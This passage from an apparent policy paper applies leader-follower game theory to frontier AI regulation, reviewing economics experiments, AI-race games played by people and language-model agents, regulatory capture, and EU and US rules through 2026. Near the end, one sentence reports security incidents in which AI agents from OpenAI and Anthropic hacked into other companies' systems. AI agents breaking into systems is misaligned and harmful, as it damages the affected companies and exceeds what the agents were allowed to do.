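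John Morgan and Várdy ran an experiment that varied the cost of observing the leader's choice. According to Poulsen, followers paid to look less often as the cost rose, and leaders kept their advantage when the cost was low. But the players didn't behave as the mixed equilibrium predicts. *The Fragility of Commitment* offers a possible explanation. It shows that in many standard games, a small observation cost leaves both sides with the same payoffs as if the leader's move were invisible. It also shows that commitment regains its value if players make mistakes, because a follower that expects occasional mistakes has a reason to look.

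Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, found that when rivals must pay to observe a commitment, it loses its value in contests but keeps it in tournaments if the cost is low enough. The race example is a contest in this sense, because a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total speed. A lab that publicly commits to caution may therefore gain nothing if its rivals have to pay to verify the commitment.

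A follower may even prefer not to know what the leader has chosen. In the payoff table, the developer gets 2 if it can see the standard and 6 if it can't, provided the regulator knows whether it can. Poulsen tested whether people exploit this in a bargaining game, where two players demand shares of 100 points and get nothing if their demands add up to more. The player who moved second could first commit openly to not seeing the other's demand. Of the study's 254 participants, 72 played this version, for 15 rounds. Most second movers eventually learned not to look at the demand, but this took them much longer than it took players in other versions to learn to look. Companies can't gain much by ignoring a published law, but if the law is vague, they may have a reason not to ask how the regulator interprets it.

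### What happens when people play these games

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested Bagwell's claim with students in Berlin. The leader chose between two actions, and the follower received a signal of the choice before responding. The leader earned 4.80 German marks and the follower 2.40 in the leader-follower outcome, compared with 3.20 and 4.80 in the simultaneous outcome.

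To create the noise, participants drew numbered chips from an urn of 100, and the draw determined whether the signal was correct. Everyone had a new, anonymous partner in each round.

| Error rate | Participants | Rounds | Leader-follower outcome | Simultaneous outcome | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 | 69% | 22% | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 40 | 5 | 74% | 13% | 19 of 20 |
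| 10% | 40 | 5 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 22 | 10 | 61% | 24% | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's equilibrium predicts that followers will ignore the signal, but they ignored signals that the leader had committed in only 16 of 212 cases. They mostly treated these signals as true, and leaders learned to rely on this. The slightly lower figure without noise seems to come from boredom, since several leaders switched actions for no apparent reason once they understood the game.

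Noise mattered more at the start. In the first round, 15 of 20 leaders committed without noise, but only 7 of 20 did with a 10% error rate. A regulator writing the first rules for a new technology is in a situation more like the first round than the last.

Followers are less accommodating in market experiments than theory predicts. *Stackelberg beats Cournot* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2001) used a standard market in which the price is 30 minus the two firms' total output and each unit costs 6 to make. In equilibrium, firms that choose simultaneously each produce 8 and earn 64, while a leader produces 12 and earns 72 and its follower produces 6 and earns 36. In the simultaneous markets, randomly matched players settled at the equilibrium. In the leader-follower markets, leaders on average produced less than 12 and followers more than 6. Huck, Müller and Normann attribute these deviations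 to players' dislike of earning less than the other player.

Very little resistance from the follower is enough to cancel the leader's advantage. If the leader produces 12 units and the follower makes 6.67 instead of 6, the leader earns only 64, the same as in simultaneous play, while the follower loses just 0.44 of its 36. A small deviation from its best response always reduces the follower's payoff only slightly, but it can reduce the leader's much more. Similarly, in the earlier worked example, with k = 0.5 and a standard of 1.5, a developer that does 0.25 less safety work than is best for it loses about 0.03, while the regulator loses 0.25, twice what it gained by leading.

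Companies may not resent a regulator the way students resent a richer partner, because a regulator and a company have no common scale for comparing earnings. Companies also decide in groups, and some earlier research suggested that groups are more selfish than individuals and closer to game theory's predictions. Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist?*, compared individuals with three-person teams in the same market, using 324 participants. Teams discussed their decisions by electronic chat and had to agree unanimously.

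Müller and Tan found no significant difference between teams and individuals in markets that ran only once. Over 15 rounds, teams were further from the equilibrium than individuals. Teams that led produced less than individuals who led, and teams that followed deviated more from their best responses than individuals who followed. Some followers always maximised their immediate profit, while others rewarded modest leaders and punished greedy ones. Similarly, a frontier developer that deals with the same agency for years may have reasons to resist it that a one-off model leaves out.

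These experiments test how followers behave, and sometimes whether leaders use a power to commit that the experimenter has given them. They don't test whether a regulator could commit. A 1995 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters, which Poulsen describes, comes closest to rule-making. A "peasant" decided how much to invest and a "dictator" decided how much of the return to tax. When the dictator had to fix the tax rate first, rates were lower, investment was higher, and efficiency was twice as high as when the dictator set the rate after the peasant had invested. But the experiment made the tax rate irrevocable, whereas a legislature can change its mind.

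### People in an AI race

The race models assume that developers weigh speed against danger and respond sensibly to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 people into two-player races. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so the players didn't know which round would be the last.

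*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reuses the game and sets out its payoffs. Unsafe development earns 1.4 more per round than Safe development, whatever the rival does. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which tied players split. A winner, but not a loser, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

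A player's best response depends heavily on what the rival does. In a nine-round race, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, a player whose rival always chooses Safe can expect a payoff of 59 from always choosing Safe and about 99 from choosing Unsafe just once, which is enough to win. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, also always choosing Unsafe yields only 6.8 on average, because a setback is so likely. Choosing Safe once and letting the rival win yields 16.6.

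Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The paper's other findings come from exploratory analyses that followed these null results.

The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice. In the fullest statistical models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just done so. This is consistent with the race example, where a lab not covered by the rule became safer when the regulator made its rival slow down. It suggests that a rule binding one lab could influence another lab that sees the first one's behavior change.

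The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates imply that a lead slightly increased the player's odds of choosing Unsafe again.

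Taking risks when behind may also be a sensible response to the rules. A player that finishes behind gets no prize and faces no setback, so Unsafe choices can't hurt it unless it catches up. Frontier AI is different if a trailing developer's accident would harm the developer and everyone else. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports another experiment, in which players put in the most effort when they were tied. Those players did not choose between safe and unsafe work, but the result is a reason to doubt that trailing always makes people push harder.

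Fernández Domingos and Han estimate how noisy the choices were by fitting an evolutionary model. If payoffs strongly affect which strategies spread, the model predicts that most players always choose Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move when it is 60%, and start with Safe and then copy when it is 90%. The model fitted the data best when payoffs had very little influence (a selection strength of 0.01 instead of 2) and players switched strategies at random 5% of the time instead of 2%. Real choices were therefore much less sensitive to payoffs than best-response models assume.

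Raising the maximum probability of a setback from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on behaviour. This finding may matter most to a regulator, who can't assume that developers will respond in proportion when a penalty becomes more likely. However, the experiment had no regulator, and a legal penalty may be easier to notice than a risk that builds up gradually.

### Language models in the same games

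Pham and colleagues had agents based on seven language models play the race in groups of two to five. They also used 41 short tests to check whether the agents understood the game, with tasks such as recalling the rules, tracking each player's position and calculating expected payoffs. Agents that recalled the rules well were often poor at tracking and arithmetic. Giving an agent the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels it used for its answers, could change its later choices even though the game stayed the same.

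Models that chose Unsafe equally often overall could still respond quite differently to risk, to a rival's moves and to being behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used language models to play users, developers and regulators in the game by Alalawi and colleagues. In each run, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large controlled all three players, who chose without communicating. When users couldn't check the regulator's record, evolutionary theory usually predicted that users would adopt AI, developers would build it unsafely and regulators wouldn't enforce the rules. GPT-4o agents playing users mostly refused to adopt AI, and those playing regulators enforced the rules more often than predicted,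 especially when the reward for catching an unsafe developer was high.

The two models also produced different results under a policy that let users see the regulator's record. GPT-4o agents moved towards trust, safe development and enforcement, but Mistral Large agents showed little trust. The payoffs were identical, so a government that used such a simulation to test the policy would get a result that depended on the model it chose.

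Language-model agents are weak evidence about how companies behave. An agent that misreads its position in the race may still make plausible moves, but for the wrong reasons. It also has no investors, lawyers or staff. Its answers may reflect what people have written about AI regulation more than the payoffs in the game, which Buscemi and colleagues suggest as a reason GPT-4o departed from the theory. Like the experiments with people, these simulations don't include a regulator that announces a rule and has to keep it.

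### When the regulator misjudges developers' responses

Behaviour in experiments varies so much that a regulator should be cautious about its own predictions. In the earlier worked example, the regulator moved first and expected its standard to encourage safety work (k = 0.5), but the standard crowded it out (k = −0.5). The regulator got 0.625, and would have got 1 if it had ignored the response.

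When the regulator is right about the sign of the response, acting fully on its belief raises its payoff by 0.125 compared with ignoring the response. When it is wrong, its payoff falls by 0.375. Acting fully on its belief is therefore worthwhile only if it is more than 75% sure of the sign.

A regulator with less confidence can still benefit by adjusting the standard less. If it is 75% sure that k is 0.5 rather than −0.5, its average estimate is 0.25 and its best standard is 1.25. A standard of 1.25 raises its expected payoff by about 0.03, while a standard of 1.5 would not raise it at all. If the regulator is only 50% sure, its best standard is 1, the same as if it had ignored the response.

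### When the regulator shares some of industry's aims

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an agency serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. Capture can result from lobbying, from officials who hope to work for the companies later, or from how the agency is funded. In the game used by Buscemi and colleagues, the developer's revenue depends on adoption, and so does the regulator's funding, for example through taxes on AI sales. Both therefore benefit from more adoption, whether or not the product is safe.

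In a model, capture changes the regulator's payoff. Suppose the regulator in the worked example puts 80% weight on the public's payoff, W, and 20% on the developer's. The developer knows this and responds as before. The table compares the results with those of a regulator that cares only about the public.

| | Standard, public aims only | Public's payoff | Standard, 20% weight on developer | Public's payoff |
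|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, simultaneous | 1 | 2.00 | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| k = 0.5, regulator leads | 1.5 | 2.125 | 1.47 | 2.124 |
| k = −0.5, simultaneous | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| k = −0.5, regulator leads | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.13 | 1.06 |

If the standard encourages safety work (k = 0.5), mild capture does little harm when the regulator leads. The developer also benefits from some of the extra safety work, so its aims are fairly close to the regulator's. The public still gets more from a mildly captured regulator that moves first than from a fully public-spirited one that moves at the same time as the developer.

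If the standard crowds out safety work (k = −0.5), the public does worse when a partly captured regulator leads (a payoff of 1.06) than when the regulator and developer move simultaneously (1.11). The leader's guarantee covers only the regulator's own payoff, so a regulator whose aims differ from the public's can use its commitment to benefit the developer and leave the public worse off.

In simultaneous play with k = −0.5, by contrast, some sympathy for industry helps the public. A public-spirited regulator can't credibly promise to be lenient, because it will want s = 1 once the developer has done its safety work. A regulator that gives the developer a weight of about 27% will choose s = 0.5 without any promise, and this is the same level a public-spirited leader would have announced. The bias only helps if it is small, and it lowers total safety as much as the public-spirited leader would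 have.

A loose standard therefore doesn't prove capture. A standard of 0.5 could have come from a public-spirited regulator that anticipated crowding out or from a partly captured one that favoured the developer. Distinguishing the two would require evidence about how developers respond to the standard or about the regulator's funding and appointments.

A regulator that serves industry interests can still set a strict standard, because companies in the same industry can have different aims. In the supply-chain model by Laufer and colleagues, the upstream developer earns most when the downstream developer must meet a demanding minimum safety standard and the upstream developer faces none. A regulator that had adopted the upstream developer's aims would impose that standard and could describe it as tough on safety.

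## Who moves first in frontier AI rule-making today?

The frontier AI rules that exist in December 2026 don't fit a single order of play, because different parts of one law can follow different orders. Lawmakers usually announce some duties long before developers have to meet them, as a regulator that moves first would. But they often let developers set the level of safety in a document the developers write, and they seldom say how strictly they will enforce the law.

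| Rule | Fixed in advance | Left open | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Four broad duties for developers of the most powerful models | Specific measures, set out in a voluntary code | Yes, but the code isn't |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | How safe a model must be | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | How safe a model must be, some filing deadlines | Yes |
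| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | How safe a model must be | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of government access before a developer shares a model with partners | A classified threshold for which models count | No |
| White House accord | Four layers of controls and audits | Test methods and common standards | No |

### Broad duties and a detailed code in Europe

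The EU AI Act of June 2024 sorts general-purpose models mainly by the number of calculations used to train them. Developers of models above 10²³ calculations must document them and have a copyright policy. For models above 10²⁵, developers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattacks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, legislators kept these duties broad because generative AI was so new. They left the details to a Code of Practice that companies can choose to sign.

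Independent experts led the work on the code. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on reducing technical risks. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that commented. The EU therefore committed itself to the duties first, and developers then helped decide what compliance would involve. This is close to the partly fixed rules that Bizzotto and colleagues model, except that their leader makes the later choice alone.

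The code went further than companies wanted by requiring outside evaluations, which the industry said went beyond what the Act requires. But a developer can skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough. It can also skip them if it can't find suitable experts, so a developer that doesn't want outside evaluation has little reason to search hard.

The EU's AI Office can also apply the stricter duties to a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if it judges that the model poses a systemic risk. A developer that trains a smaller but equally dangerous model may therefore still face those duties. For such models, the regulator moves after the developer, but the developer knows in advance that the regulator might act.

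### State laws that developers fill in

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed the much lighter SB 53 a year later. Under SB 53, developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

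The state moved first by requiring a framework, but each developer decides how demanding its own framework is. In the earlier models' terms, SB 53 sets no floor on safety work. It may still encourage it, because customers and journalists can compare what companies have promised. But a company that expects lawmakers to turn its promises into requirements has a reason to promise less, as in the ratchet effect.

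New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has already changed a great deal. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that she and legislative leaders had by then agreed to replace a threshold based on computing costs with California's revenue threshold, lower the penalties and create an oversight office. She signed the amended version in March 2026. CSIS notes that earlier versions had also required outside evaluations and barred developers from releasing high-risk models.

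A developer that hired outside evaluators because of the first version of the bill would have prepared for a requirement that never took effect. The change resembles the postponed deadlines for cleaner cars, but it isn't a clear case of time inconsistency, because lawmakers made it before anyone had to comply and had a separate reason to match California's definitions. Developers could still reasonably conclude that an early bill doesn't reliably predict the final law.

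Officials still have to settle some of New York's requirements. The oversight office can make rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current state guidance requires these quarterly. Officials could change that schedule more easily than the legislature could change the duty to submit the summaries.

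Developers also know little about how New York will enforce the law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. Even a company certain to be caught would gain from a first violation that saved it more than $1 million, unless bad publicity or other consequences cancelled out the gain. A state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would act against companies that fail to register. The state moved first by passing the law, but its enforcement is closer to simultaneous play. In the inspection game, the regulator did much better by announcing how often it would check.

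Illinois went further by requiring independent audits in SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Requiring audits by statute commits the state to checking even when every developer seems to comply. Auditors must report violations and may face penalties if they don't, which partly solves the problem of inspectors who earn the same whether or not they look for violations. But CSIS warns that such obligations could discourage independent researchers from doing evaluations.

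These laws place most of their duties on the companies that train frontier models, rather than on those that adapt them. The supply-chain model by Laufer and colleagues gives some support for this choice, because in that model a safety floor that applies only to the upstream developer never backfires. But it deals with minimum levels of safety, while the state laws mostly require developers to disclose their own plans.

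### A classified threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. The White House then considered an order under which future models with major security implications would have to be proven safe before release. President Trump signed a much less demanding order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, directs officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" and rules out using that part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

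Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold, using a classified process that tests models' cyber capabilities. Officials may share the resulting assessments with developers "as appropriate".

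Developers can't plan around a threshold they can't see, so the government gets little of a leader's advantage by setting it first. Companies that take part may learn roughly where it lies by asking about their own models, while others have to guess. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raised a similar concern in September. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, arguing that sharing it only with the largest companies could put smaller labs at a disadvantage and lead to regulatory capture. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of it.

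It is less clear whether developers also helped set the threshold. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear*, a post on the website of the training company Enterprise DNA, relays a TechTimes report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI were helping design the criteria. The post is weak evidence because it also calls the government's review mandatory, which the order contradicts. The order gives developers a part in designing the framework but leaves the threshold to the NSA director, though officials could still have consulted companies informally.

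Before the order, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached similar agreements around the time of the order. The voluntary framework extended this practice and added the classified threshold and a role for the NSA.

A developer can decline to take part in the voluntary review, but the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for anyone who wasn't a US citizen. The developer moved first and the restriction followed. Developers who expect more such restrictions may join the voluntary review in the hope of avoiding them, so the threat of a later rule could influence them before any binding standard exists.

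### An accord that companies helped to write

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to developers moving first. President Trump and six companies (Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) signed it on 29 September. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that Zuckerberg discussed a set of principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives before the meeting. The account relies at least partly on an unnamed source.

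The accord is one page long. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and have an internal team check that its controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no single test method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

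Those standards could later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Companies would then have shaped the rule twice, by drafting the accord and by filling in its details. In the earlier models of such firms, acting before a standard arrives can lead to a weaker or stricter rule, depending on how lawmakers react. In Gan's analysis, the accord doesn't slow the race.

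The companies have a commitment problem too. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that fell behind its rivals could loosen its controls, and the others may expect this. The accord would restrain the companies more if each published its audit results, so that the others could see whether it had complied.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

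Congress could soon change how secure the state rules are. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed a change that would let more protective state laws survive.

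The original clause would make the federal standard a ceiling on state rules, protecting a developer from states that tighten their rules after it has invested in complying. The new clause would make the standard a floor, so no state could attract developers by offering weaker rules. Lawmakers in New York and California removed demanding provisions from their bills under pressure from industry, which suggests that states are tempted to loosen their rules. But with only a floor, some state might still respond with a tougher standard when a developer makes safety cheaper.

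It is uncertain whether the bill will pass. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Trump will still be in the White House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also notes that Obernolte hasn't agreed to Trahan's changes. Even if the bill passes, a later Congress could amend it, so a federal floor would commit the states more firmly than it would commit Congress.

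The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists this among the bill's main provisions. The government would act after seeing the danger, but developers would know the condition in advance. As in the earlier two-year example, the power is useful only if officials see the danger while they can still act on it.

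### Does the law follow company practice?

CSIS provides the broadest evidence that industry practice shapes the rules. It compared six state bills, the EU code, Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed in May 2024. All nine call for companies to write a safety framework, publish a version of it, and assess and mitigate risks. CSIS concludes that modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. It also cites University of Oxford researchers, who found in 2025 that companies' own frameworks matched much of the EU code.

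The dropped provisions fit the same pattern. No later state bill in the comparison includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they removed that requirement before the governor signed the bill. The final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used such evaluators. CSIS suggests that SB 53 then became a benchmark that shifted the New York and Massachusetts bills in the same direction.

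But the nine frameworks are not independent evidence, because many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on several of them. CSIS itself describes the process as "coevolution" between governments and companies. Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence lawmakers, so its resemblance to the state bills is weak evidence of what companies in general were already doing. Only three of the six state bills had become law.

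Companies' practice may also fall short of their published plans. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. In SaferAI's rating of risk management, the best company scored 34%. Companies may do some testing that they don't report, but a law that copies the best existing practice could still require a lot of new work from other companies.

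Several rules required more than companies had promised:

- Illinois requires independent audits, which SB 53 leaves optional.
- The EU code requires companies to consider risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation, that none of the state bills cover.
- Most of the laws and bills require incident reports and long-term record keeping, which aren't standard in the companies' own commitments.
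- New York requires large developers to register and submit regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

In one case, companies may have followed lawmakers' lead. CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026, lists the Illinois bill and its audit provisions as approved. Three months later, six companies promised outside audits in the White House accord. They may have been preparing for the Illinois audits, hoping to influence a federal law, or responding to the summer's security incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. The timing alone doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

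### Expertise or influence?

A regulator has good reasons to start from what developers already do. Developers know which tests work and roughly what each one costs, and a regulator that moves first but misjudges their response can do worse than if it had ignored that response. A duty that one company already meets is also clearly feasible. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the closer coordination between government and industry under Executive Order 14409. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could prevent a "race to the bottom". The race models support part of that argument, since a common standard can leave every lab better off.

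The same companies gain if the standard requires little, or if it requires things that only they can afford. The revenue threshold limits the second danger, because small companies don't have to meet the heaviest duties. But large developers can still steer the rules towards methods that suit them.

The changes to individual provisions give some indication of which explanation is stronger. If lawmakers were mainly learning from developers, they should have dropped ideas that independent experts also doubted. The shutdown requirement fits this fairly well, since CSIS reports that even Europe's strongest advocates of regulation never considered going that far. But New York and California dropped outside evaluation in the face of industry opposition, even though the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto recommended it and Bengio argued that companies shouldn't "grade their own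 homework". Industry influence therefore explains at least some of the changes better than expertise does.

That opposition may have had some merit. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so requiring audits may produce superficial ones. But New York could have delayed the audit requirement until more evaluators were available, or allowed exceptions as the EU code does. Removing it altogether suited companies that objected to outside scrutiny as well as those that worried about the shortage.

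### Why dates don't reveal who was responding

When a company's safety framework predates a law, legislators may have copied the framework, or the company may have anticipated the law. Companies signed the Seoul commitments before any of these state laws existed. But President Biden had already issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and EU negotiators were working on rules for general-purpose models at about the same time, so the companies could reasonably have expected binding rules to follow.

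A regulator can lead even if developers respond before its rule takes effect. To identify the leader, we would need to know what developers would have done if they had expected no regulation, which the drafting history can't show. It records which duties appeared in which documents, and sometimes who opposed them, but not how much safety work each one caused.

CSIS compares the contents of rules and frameworks, not what companies spend on safety. The main filings under the RAISE Act cover frameworks, incidents and risks rather than safety budgets. Developers could comply with similar frameworks even if x′(s), the response of safety work to strictness, differed between them. This response would be zero if a developer published work it had already done, negative if it moved staff from unmeasured safety work to paperwork, and positive if it expanded its safety team.
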